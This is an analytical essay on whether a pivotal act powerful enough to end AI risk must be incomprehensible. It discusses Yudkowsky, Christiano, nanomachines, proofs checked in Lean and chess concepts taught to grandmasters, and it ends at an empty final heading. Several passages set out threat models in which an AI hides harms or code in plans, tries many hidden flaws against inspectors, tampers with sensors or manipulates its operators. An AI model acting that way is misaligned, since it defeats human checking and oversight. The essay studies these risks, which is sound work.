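# Whether a Plan Powerful Enough to End AI Risk Must Be Too Complex for People to Understand

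## The claim and four questions to test it

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is one large action that stops anyone in the world from building an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity. Some writers hold that only a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, could design such an act, and that nobody could check the design beforehand. Others have proposed reaching the same end through treaties, threats or controls on a scarce input, all of which a newspaper reader can follow. The two camps disagree about whether an act that powerful has to be incomprehensible.

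### Why some people want a worldwide stop

Much of the current worry is about AI systems that do AI research. In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned that automating this research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports their warnings that change might come too fast for society to adjust, AI systems might slip out of human control, and the limits on what powerful people can do might erode. In the worst case, they wrote, losing control of AI could lead to human extinction. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems at the AI company Anthropic completed 26% of internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in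 August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

Loss of control is a concern because developers train AI systems without understanding them well. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt, nobody can reliably explain why an AI made a given decision or predict how it will behave in situations its training did not cover. A capable enough AI with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

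The argument that the stop would have to be worldwide concerns the developers who come after the first. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, argued that AI chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. Two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, he wrote, five others will have it. If the largest developers all hold back, smaller ones will get there later with less equipment. A company that builds only a weak, harmless system does not prevent this, because others can still build dangerous ones.

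People who accept some version of this reasoning want different policies. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should ban superintelligence outright. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence permanently and proposes delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). ARY News reported in *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, have asked the US government to help slow development.

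### The acute risk period and the pivotal act

The idea that someone must end a period of danger predates these proposals. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, observed that if every AI project carries some risk of catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until the period of risk ends. If, for example, each project had an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving *n* projects would be 0.98ⁿ, or about 36% after fifty projects and 13% after a hundred. Halving the risk per project would slow the decay but not stop it. Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the period: international coordination, a "sovereign" AI that acts on its own authority, a human project that AI empowers, and some other decisive technological advantage.

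In this report, the "acute risk period" is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) used the phrase in a fundraising post, reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to learn and think if it is to choose well about the long run, and that it must first end the acute risk period to get one. MIRI expected people to need a new technology to do that. It thought the most likely way to get one in time was to have an early artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) carry out a small set of engineering tasks.

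According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI changed its emphasis in 2023 and began working towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. It still described the goal as ending the acute risk period.

A "pivotal act" here means one large action that ends the acute risk period by stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI. This is closer to Yudkowsky's usage in *AGI Ruin* than to the term's original definition. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term dates from a 2015 article on Arbital, an explanatory website, and spread widely only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Arbital defined it more broadly, as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". That included, for example, copying human researchers into computers so that they could do centuries of safety work, which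 would not in itself stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

The same post complains that people also stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply adds that a delay can count if it comes with a second plan that turns the extra time into lasting safety, so six years is enough for a second plan that takes six years.

Some people would drop the term. One commenter on the post compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe with many layers of defence and rarely with one heroic intervention. Another replied that people can't use a general rule about complex systems to recognise an exception to it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes reaching the same result through many acts by many people and institutions, which requires more coordination but may involve less extreme risk-taking. A treaty, with its inspectors, courts and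 national laws, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Here it can count as one act, because somebody can write it down as one plan and somebody else can try to understand it.

### The claim, and two weaker ones

The simplest version of the claim is that a pivotal act, one that changes the whole strategic situation, must work in ways people cannot follow. *AGI Ruin* gives a more guarded version, in which Yudkowsky exempts anything people could "go do right now". He argues that any other pivotal act will depend on an AI "figuring out things about the world we don't know", so people will not know enough to work out all of the plan's consequences. His main example is a swarm of machines that destroys the world's AI chips.

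Two other claims are often made alongside this one. The first is that pivotal acts are hard to carry out. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown might prove more difficult to arrange than Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons were. That may well be right, but the difficulty there is getting governments and companies to agree, and they can refuse to sign a draft they fully understand.

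The second is that nobody has yet found a pivotal act that is both strong enough and safe. Yudkowsky reports this about his own circle, then also claims that no such act exists, which needs different support. A failed search is some evidence for that claim, but how much depends on who searched and where. It also doesn't show that a successful plan would be complex, since one might fit on a page that a schoolchild could read.

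The word "must" makes this a claim about every sufficiently powerful act. One such act that people could understand would refute it, while any number of incomprehensible ones would only make it more likely. Past acts unrelated to AI can test the general inference from "powerful" to "incomprehensible", but they cannot show by themselves that an equally understandable act would end the acute risk period.

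### Leverage

Acts differ in leverage, which is the size of their effect on the world compared with the effort, material and instructions they take.

A light switch is a small example, since moving a finger a few millimetres lights a room. A large one is Sweden's change from driving on the left to driving on the right on the morning of 3 September 1967. The instruction fits in one short sentence, and drivers across the country obeyed it within minutes.

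In both cases, the leverage depends on the system as well as the act. The energy for the light comes from a power station, and the switch only releases it. If an electrician cuts the wire behind the wall, flipping the switch does nothing. The Swedish order likewise relied on what was already in place: licensed drivers, police, a habit of obeying road rules, and each driver's strong wish to be on the same side as everyone else. The same order would do nothing in a place with no traffic authority. A very short instruction can therefore have a vast effect when the system is already set up to respond to it.

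When comparing cases, it matters whether we count the preparation as part of the plan. Sweden's final order seems to have enormous leverage on its own, but a good deal less if we include the four years of preparation and the work of changing road signs and junctions all over the country. Sometimes, though, other people have already done the preparation for their own reasons, as the builders of the power grid did, so the planner doesn't have to do it.

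A plan's description length is the number of bits in its shortest complete statement. The same example shows that this length depends on what counts as part of the plan. The rule "drive on the right" takes very few bits to state, while the full schedule of works needed to carry it out, junction by junction, takes many, even though a road engineer would understand every item.

### Four questions

"Incomprehensible" can mean several things, and an argument can slide from one to another without anyone noticing. Four questions separate them:

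1. Can people follow the steps?
2. Do people know the principles by which the plan works?
3. Can people predict the main effects?
4. Could someone hide a harm in the plan from a checker?

A plan is legible if a competent person can follow its steps, working principle and main effects before anyone carries it out, and if a checker could not easily miss a harm in it. An opaque plan fails at least one of the four questions. The third question covers only main effects because nobody can foresee all the effects of any plan, even a new bus timetable. Yudkowsky's wording in *AGI Ruin* is stricter, because he writes of understanding "all the effects" of an AI's actions.

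A plan can fail any one of these questions and pass the other three.

The construction drawings for a large office tower fail on the number of steps, since they may run to many thousands of sheets, more than one person can hold in mind. Yet every sheet is routine. Engineers know why steel beams carry loads, and they can calculate how the building will behave in a storm. A dishonest designer who wanted a weak joint would have to draw it on some sheet, where an inspector could see that it broke the building code. Because length is the only problem, a team of inspectors can check the drawings.

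Aspirin failed the question about principles for most of a century. The drug company Bayer began selling it in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain and fever until 1971. Before then, doctors could still give simple directions for taking it and say reliably what it would do, because so many people had already taken it. Yudkowsky gives a stronger example in *AGI Ruin*. A thirteenth-century engineer who saw the complete design of an air conditioner would still not understand why the air comes out cold. The design also fails the question about effects, at least until someone switches the machine on.

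Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia is an example of a failure on effects. Austin, a landowner in the colony of Victoria, released about two dozen rabbits in 1859 so that he could hunt them. The step was simple, everyone knew that rabbits breed, and nobody was concealing anything. But Austin had no idea that the release had such immense leverage, and within about fifty years rabbits had overrun most of the continent.

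Dual_EC_DRBG is an example of the fourth and least familiar failure. The US standards agency published it in 2006 as a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The method was short, cryptographers knew the mathematics, and it produced random-looking numbers as promised. But it also contained two fixed values whose origin the agency did not explain. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever chose those values could have kept secret a relation between them that would let anyone who knew it predict the output. No amount of studying the values would reveal whether anyone knew it. This is why the fourth question uses the word "could". A plan fails it if the plan might contain a harm and a checker would have no way to tell whether it does.

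These failures call for different remedies, though people often use the words for them ("complex", "novel", "unpredictable" and "deceptive") almost interchangeably. More inspectors, more time and better software help with complexity. Research and teaching help with novelty. The usual remedy for unpredictability is a small-scale trial, but that may be unavailable for a pivotal act because, as Yudkowsky remarks, nobody gets a thousand failed tries at one. Deception is different because it depends on who made the plan as well as on what the plan contains. Tower drawings from a saboteur deserve more suspicion than the same drawings from a firm that has put up sound buildings for forty years. Yudkowsky is concerned about an AI that can choose what it shows people in order to mislead them.

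One failure can make another more likely. A longer plan has more places to hide something, and an unknown principle makes a plan's effects harder to predict. But each of these links needs its own argument. A plan's length alone doesn't show whether it is safe to trust. Each case that follows gets a separate answer to each of the four questions, beginning with the destruction of the world's AI chips.

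## Destroying every AI chip with nanomachines

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and AI developers train their largest systems on many thousands of them. Here "GPUs" means AI chips in general. If all these chips vanished and nobody could make more, almost all work on advanced AI would stop.

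### What the machines would have to do

In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), a written dialogue with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, Yudkowsky described the tool as "self-replicating open-air nanosystems". These would be microscopic machines that copy themselves, travel through the air and melt GPUs. He gave no design, but the plan would need roughly these stages:

1. An AI designs a machine about the size of a bacterium that can move, draw power from its surroundings and build copies of itself.
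2. Somebody makes the first one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes how a hostile AI might do this. It emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays an unsuspecting person to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds the real machines.
3. The machines multiply, using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air.
4. They find the world's GPUs and tell them apart from the chips that run ventilators and power stations.
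5. They melt the GPUs without starting fires or hurting anyone.
6. They stop multiplying, but enough of them stay active to destroy any GPUs that factories make later. Engineers would try to disguise the new chips or get ordinary processors to do the same work.

Most of the plan's power would come from the machines' ability to copy themselves. Suppose each machine weighs about a trillionth of a gram, as much as a bacterium, and copies itself once an hour. If the machines never ran short of material, a single one would multiply into more than a thousand tonnes of machines after 70 hours.

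People could not understand the steps of this plan, because the instructions would have to cover every place a GPU might be, from a server hall to a bedroom, and every obstacle to reaching it. Inspectors can check the lengthy drawings for an office tower against a building code, but nobody has written such a code for nanomachines.

People know only some of the principles behind such machines. Physicists understand how atoms bond, and bacteria show that microscopic objects can copy themselves. But nobody knows how to build a self-copying machine that does a chosen job in the open world and then stops. This also makes the main effects hard to predict. Machines tested in a sealed chamber may behave differently after seventy rounds of copying in a city.

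A designer could also hide something harmful in the plan. Yudkowsky imagines an AI hiding the code for a new superintelligence in the design of its nanomachines. A cruder method would be to add pacemaker chips to the list of things to melt.

One reader of the dialogue asked why this would be much harder than making self-driving cars safe, since the machines could follow simple rules. Another replied that the hard part is the AI that designs the machines. The first reader answered that people could still test a design in simulations and isolated environments, even if they could never have invented it. Such tests would probably catch many accidents, but they would catch less sabotage, because a saboteur can design a machine to behave well until it leaves the laboratory.

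### A "mild overestimate"

Yudkowsky does not recommend burning all GPUs. In *AGI Ruin* he calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that someone would need to stop others from destroying the world within six months or three years. He thinks sending nanomachines to hunt GPUs in the open would be needlessly hard to do safely. But every pivotal act he knows of is outside the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider respectable to discuss. He therefore picked an example he could honestly disown when somebody objected. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind but did not describe it.

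He also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, by asking how each would apply to a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He finds that many proposals fail because the system they describe is either too weak to do this or no longer easy to make safe.

All this limits what we can learn from the example about pivotal acts in general. Yudkowsky chose it because it is powerful and obviously unacceptable, and he says something simpler would do. The nanomachines fail on all four questions, but the simpler act, which he did not describe, might fail on fewer.

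### From great power to a plan nobody can check

The general argument is spread over several numbered items of *AGI Ruin*. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. From item 6: someone has to stop every other developer, willing or not, soon after the first dangerous AI becomes possible.
2. From items 6 and 7: this takes great power over the world, more than any AI could supply if it were weak enough to be harmless.
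3. From item 7: people cannot do it by themselves, because their opponents do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are.
4. From items 28 and 30: the act will therefore depend on an AI that considers options people would miss and knows facts they do not know.
5. From items 29 and 30: the plan will take effect in a world that people only partly understand, so without those facts they cannot work out all its results by reading it.
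6. From item 36: seeing the whole plan will not be enough, as with the air conditioner shown to a thirteenth-century engineer.
7. From item 30: no AI can produce a plan that would save the world and that people could make safe by checking it first.

The argument starts from the premise that the plan needs great power. Steps 3 and 4 go from needing power to needing knowledge that people lack, and step 5 goes from that lack of knowledge to the conclusion that people can't check the plan. Someone could accept the premise and reject either inference.

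A plan powerful enough to end AI risk may not require knowledge that people lack. People can fail to do something because they don't know how or because others refuse to cooperate, and Item 7 is about opponents who refuse. A new technology such as nanomachines might get around those opponents, but they might also change their minds.

Item 30 exempts acts that people can carry out now, so a treaty that governments can adopt today is not a direct counterexample. If too many governments refuse, the treaty does fall under item 30, and he would expect success to depend on something an AI figures out. But the AI would be figuring out how to persuade the governments. The treaty itself would be as easy to understand as before, however the AI persuaded them.

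Even if people don't know enough to devise a plan, it doesn't follow that they can't check it, because checking an answer can take far less knowledge than finding it. Few people could quickly find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who hears "83 and 97" can confirm the answer with a pencil. Yudkowsky accepts this for mathematics. He told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, he would switch to that line of research at once. A simple program can check such a proof, whoever wrote it. But he doesn't think that any pivotal act consists of proving a theorem. No rules settle whether a nanomachine is safe in the way that the rules of logic settle whether a proof is correct.

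The air conditioner example supports less than it seems to, because the principle that the thirteenth-century engineer lacks can be explained briefly. A liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases heat when it condenses, so a machine that makes it evaporate indoors and condense outdoors moves heat out of the house. The engineer would already know that wet skin feels cold in the wind, and a patient teacher could start from there. So people may be able to understand a plan that relies on an unfamiliar principle once they have been taught the principle.

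In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses the example mainly for plans that act on human minds, where the lesson would be harder to give. He points out that people understand hypnosis, psychosis and even optical illusions poorly, so an AI could manipulate them by a method they saw in full and still did not understand. If the AI is the only teacher, people have to trust its lesson as well as its plan.

### Counting plans

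None of these steps is about length, but many people picture a superhuman plan as enormously long, and a simple counting argument seems to support them. Suppose each plan is a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2^n possible plans. Shortening a plan by c bits means describing it in at most n − c bits, in a language agreed on beforehand. Counting every length from zero up, there are only 2^(n−c+1) − 1 descriptions that short, and each can stand for only one plan. So fewer than a fraction 2^(1−c) of all n-bit plans can be shortened by c bits.

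For example, there are 1,024 ten-bit plans but only 255 descriptions of seven bits or fewer, so at most 24.9% of the plans can shrink by three bits or more, just under the limit of 2^(−2), or 25%. However long the plans are, fewer than one in 500 can shrink by ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 500,000 by twenty or more. A plan of a million characters, about as long as two novels, takes eight million bits. Fewer than one in 10^24,082 plans of that length can shrink by even 1%.

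Nobody chooses a plan by drawing one at random from this set, since almost all of the strings are gibberish. A plan drawn that way would almost certainly be long and have no pattern to help a reader. A sensible search tries short plans early, because they take less work to write down and test. If a one-paragraph plan works, a search in order of length will find it before it reaches anything as long as a novel.

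Padding also makes long plans look more important than they are. Suppose a working plan takes 300 bits, about enough for a short paragraph of well-compressed English. Adding 700 bits of noise to the end can produce 2^700 different 1,000-bit strings, and all of them work if the people who carry out the plan ignore the noise. Almost none of these strings has a description much shorter than 1,000 bits, but a reader needs to understand only the first 300.

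There are about 2 × 10^90 different strings of 300 bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Whether any of them describes a way to end the acute risk period depends on facts about governments, chip factories and AI, so counting the strings cannot show whether a short plan would work.

Yudkowsky seems to expect short answers, at least to the problem of making AI safe. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines getting a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and guesses that people could use it to build a safe superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to the ReLU, a function inside neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Researchers took decades to settle on the ReLU, even though it can be written as max(x, 0). Until then, most of them used the sigmoid, a more complicated function that works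 much worse in networks with many layers.

A short plan can also have effects that are hard to foresee. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found ten instructions that make a very simple kind of computer, started on a blank tape, run for 47,176,870 steps and then stop. Nobody would guess this from reading the instructions. Conversely, a long text without any pattern can be easy to use. A one-time pad, which spies use to encrypt messages, is a book of random digits that nobody can shorten, but a clerk can learn to use it in a few minutes.

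### The plan or the planner

Much of the dialogue with Ngo is about whether danger comes from a plan or from the AI that makes it. Ngo suggested that an AI might write excellent plans for people to read without pursuing any goals of its own. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a mindless time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no goals, but following its outputs would kill people whenever their deaths led to more paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from any strong search for ways to reach a goal, and that it makes little difference whether the AI or people carry out the results.

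Ngo then proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer but said that anyone could give it the real world as its next hypothetical. Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

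When Ngo suggested letting the AI give only a short, high-level description of its plan, Yudkowsky responded with a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is perfectly safe but useless. "The danger is in how hard the agent has to work", he wrote, meaning the work needed to devise the plan. He also asked why, if humans could understand a plan that saves the world, they had not already come up with it themselves.

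Yudkowsky measures a plan's danger by the effort it takes to find, so his case does not depend on the plan being long. Even a one-sentence plan can take enormous effort to find. His measure is reasonable when a checker would have to repeat the search to judge the result, but less so when the checker can verify the result without repeating the search, as with a proof.

Ngo and Yudkowsky hardly discussed whether a pivotal act could be like that. Ngo had suggested using surveillance to restrict the spread of AGI, and persuading world leaders to restrict its development. Yudkowsky replied that AI would contribute little to monitoring, so people could start monitoring now if it were politically possible. Arguments compelling enough to persuade the leaders, he said, would amount to superhuman manipulation. Ngo thought they probably disagreed about geopolitics too, but he preferred to talk about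 how minds work, and the conversation returned to that.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, rejected the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). "No particular act needs to be pivotal", he wrote. He argued that safe AI systems could lower the risk gradually by speeding up safety research, demonstrating the dangers convincingly and using up the "free energy", such as easy profits or badly protected computers, that a hostile AI might need for explosive growth.

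Christiano also doubted that a single decisive act would be wise. An AI company powerful enough to take away everyone's computers could dictate terms to every government, and governments would treat it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence had a better chance, even though success would be unusual by historical standards. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch argues for spreading the work over many institutions. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no act by a weak, harmless AI would be enough, but he thinks a single company's plan to do all the work alone would make relations between AI companies and armed forces more dangerous.

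Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argued that checking a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research and development. He also expected early powerful AI systems to learn from small tasks with quick feedback and then combine their skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. Leading companies have since trained their models in much this way. If such a project produced a plan, it would presumably also produce drafts, tests and arguments for people to examine.

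A good answer from Yudkowsky's side is that most experience with research and development comes from projects whose designers want them to succeed. Unlike a bridge designer, a hostile AI could deliberately put flaws where inspectors are least likely to look. Suppose the inspectors catch 99% of hidden harms, and the AI can privately try 500 different ones on an accurate model of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. The AI then has to submit only that one. Christiano himself lists a similar difficulty for safety research in a footnote. An AI might tamper with sensors by using facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering, even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time.

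Yudkowsky's question to Ngo about why people have not already carried out a plan they can understand is also a fair one. Many clever people have looked for an easy way to end the danger, so if a simple plan needed only cleverness, one of them should probably have found it by now. But a plan that needs consent can go unused for years and then succeed. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved switching to the right eight years later, though the idea had been just as easy to understand in 1955.

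### Changes of view since 2022

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about which act to recommend. In 2021 he told Ngo that monitoring every AGI project was politically unrealistic, and that any version governments would accept would be too weak. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international ban on building superintelligence and for monitoring the computing power needed to build it. MIRI staff have drafted a treaty to establish the ban. Yudkowsky does not appear to have withdrawn item 30, and its exemption leaves room for such a ban.

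Christiano does not appear to have withdrawn his objections either, but he may have become less confident in a slow takeoff, which they depend on. According to someone who spoke to him in 2026, he now gives only a 40% chance that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A faster takeoff would leave less time to reduce the risk through many separate steps.

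## Proofs, algorithms and chess ideas found by machines

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people who could not have found a plan will not be able to check it. When he published *AGI Ruin* in 2022, there was little evidence on this, because AI systems had made few discoveries that experts had tried and failed to make. By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved hundreds of problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for years. People understand some of these solutions well enough to rewrite them, but so far can only check others.

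### Connecting a network cheaply

Suppose an electricity company wants to connect a set of towns and knows the price of every possible power line. Computer scientists call the cheapest set of lines that connects all the towns a minimum spanning tree. An easy way to find it is to go through the lines from cheapest to most expensive and build each one unless its two towns are already connected. But sorting the lines by price takes a long time when there are billions of them.

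Theorists wanted a linear-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows in proportion to the number of possible lines. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found one that makes random choices. The best algorithm without random choices, which Bernard Chazelle published in 2000, was slower by a factor that stays at four or below for any network anyone could build. Removing that factor has little practical value, but Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, called it a huge open problem. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

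*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved the problem on 23 November 2026. Aaronson quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. They may have had AI help with that too, but it is hard to simplify an argument without understanding it. So specialists could follow at least one idea that people had failed to find for decades, once AI had found it.

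In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for the same problem. They proved that no algorithm that avoids random choices and learns about prices only by comparing them could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they could not determine how fast theirs was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing prices, as the open problem required, the 2002 algorithm must run in linear time too. In that case, people had a solution for 24 years and understood every step of it without knowing that it was a solution.

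### Checking without understanding

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the most famous problems in mathematics is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. The hard part is making several enormous terms in the equations cancel exactly enough to keep the outside force smooth.

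About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, producing some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone reading day and night would need roughly 700 years to read them all. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach the agents used. The search was still extremely large, and Yudkowsky measures a plan's danger by the work needed to find it. But nobody had to repeat or read the search to check the proof. Another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and verifying it there.

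Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that goes back about a century to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". Lean, a proof-checking program, has more elaborate rules but works on the same principle, testing whether each step fits a rule. This checking requires no understanding of the proof's subject. Nor does it depend on the author's honesty, because a false step breaks the rules however persuasive it looks.

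A bug in the checker could let a false proof through, and Lean has had at least one bug of that kind. A more ordinary danger is that the computer checks a proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although the checker would reject any attempted proof of it.

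A person therefore has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof. This is usually easy for an expert, but stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

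The October papers also include the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after their release, that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving it for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

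Part of her complaint was about bad writing, which someone can fix. Within two weeks, a colleague had asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version and got one, according to a post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). The post predicts that people will eventually read and understand the proofs, but this will take time. First drafts can also be far longer than necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut its Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

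Some of the new proofs have a simple outline. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes one about painting the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours are too few, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI has since used AI to rule out five. The AI proved that if any five-colour painting exists, then a mathematically better-behaved one exists too, and that no such well-behaved painting is possible. Gasarch had assumed, when he heard of the result, that the AI had found a bigger network. Both halves of the proof take a lot of work, but the outline is easier to take in than de Grey's network.

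Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about the worth of a proof that has been checked but that no one can understand. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people ideas they can understand and share. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Both complaints are reasonable if the purpose of mathematics is understanding. Someone who only needs to know whether a plan is safe could do without that understanding if there were a checker for plans as reliable as Lean.

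### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became much better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas that AlphaZero used but human players did not, and then teach them to grandmasters.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network turns the position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the better line a higher score at every step:

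v · z(better) ≥ v · z(worse)

Here v · z means multiplying each number in z by its weight in v and adding up the results. Many choices of v can pass this test, so the researchers picked the one whose weights had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This tends to make most weights zero, so the concept depends on only a few features of the position.

The researchers discarded concepts that also showed up in human games. They then tried teaching each remaining concept to another AI that had not learned it, and kept those that helped it choose better moves. They turned these concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side.

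Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and then tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set. They learned the concepts from examples, without anyone having to put them into words. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

The experiment had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice or from learning to expect surprising answers. The researchers had already discarded every concept they could not teach to another AI. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share of them. It is still evidence against the idea that people cannot understand a principle if they failed to discover it.

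### Judging plans without a rulebook

Fixed rules determine the result of a chess game and whether a proof is valid, but no such rules exist for a plan for the world. Yudkowsky thinks people cannot judge the safety of such a plan by inspecting it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement of a much less ambitious kind of plan, proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. AI models then had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart.

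The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that another human expert would agree 77% of the time. They took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in a different discussion pair, and counted how often the proposal the original experts preferred scored higher. For 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals, the same outside researcher had scored both, and agreement was 83%.

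Those figures come from the easier cases. The estimated agreement between the researchers was only 53% before they discussed the proposals and before the study selected the clearest preferences. Some had misread a proposal, but others disagreed about how well a technique would work. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the model had used few tokens and apparently could not search the web. More time might have helped both the researchers and the model.

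The proposals were ordinary documents in the researchers' own field, with steps they could follow and principles they mostly knew. The researchers found it hard to predict which project would turn out to be valuable. The study cannot show who was right, because it measured agreement with experts and nobody carried out the projects. It also gives some reason to doubt that Christiano's rule that checking is easier than producing applies here. An AI could readily write proposals that experts took seriously, but newer models struggled to rank them as the experts did.

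### Writing a rulebook for the world

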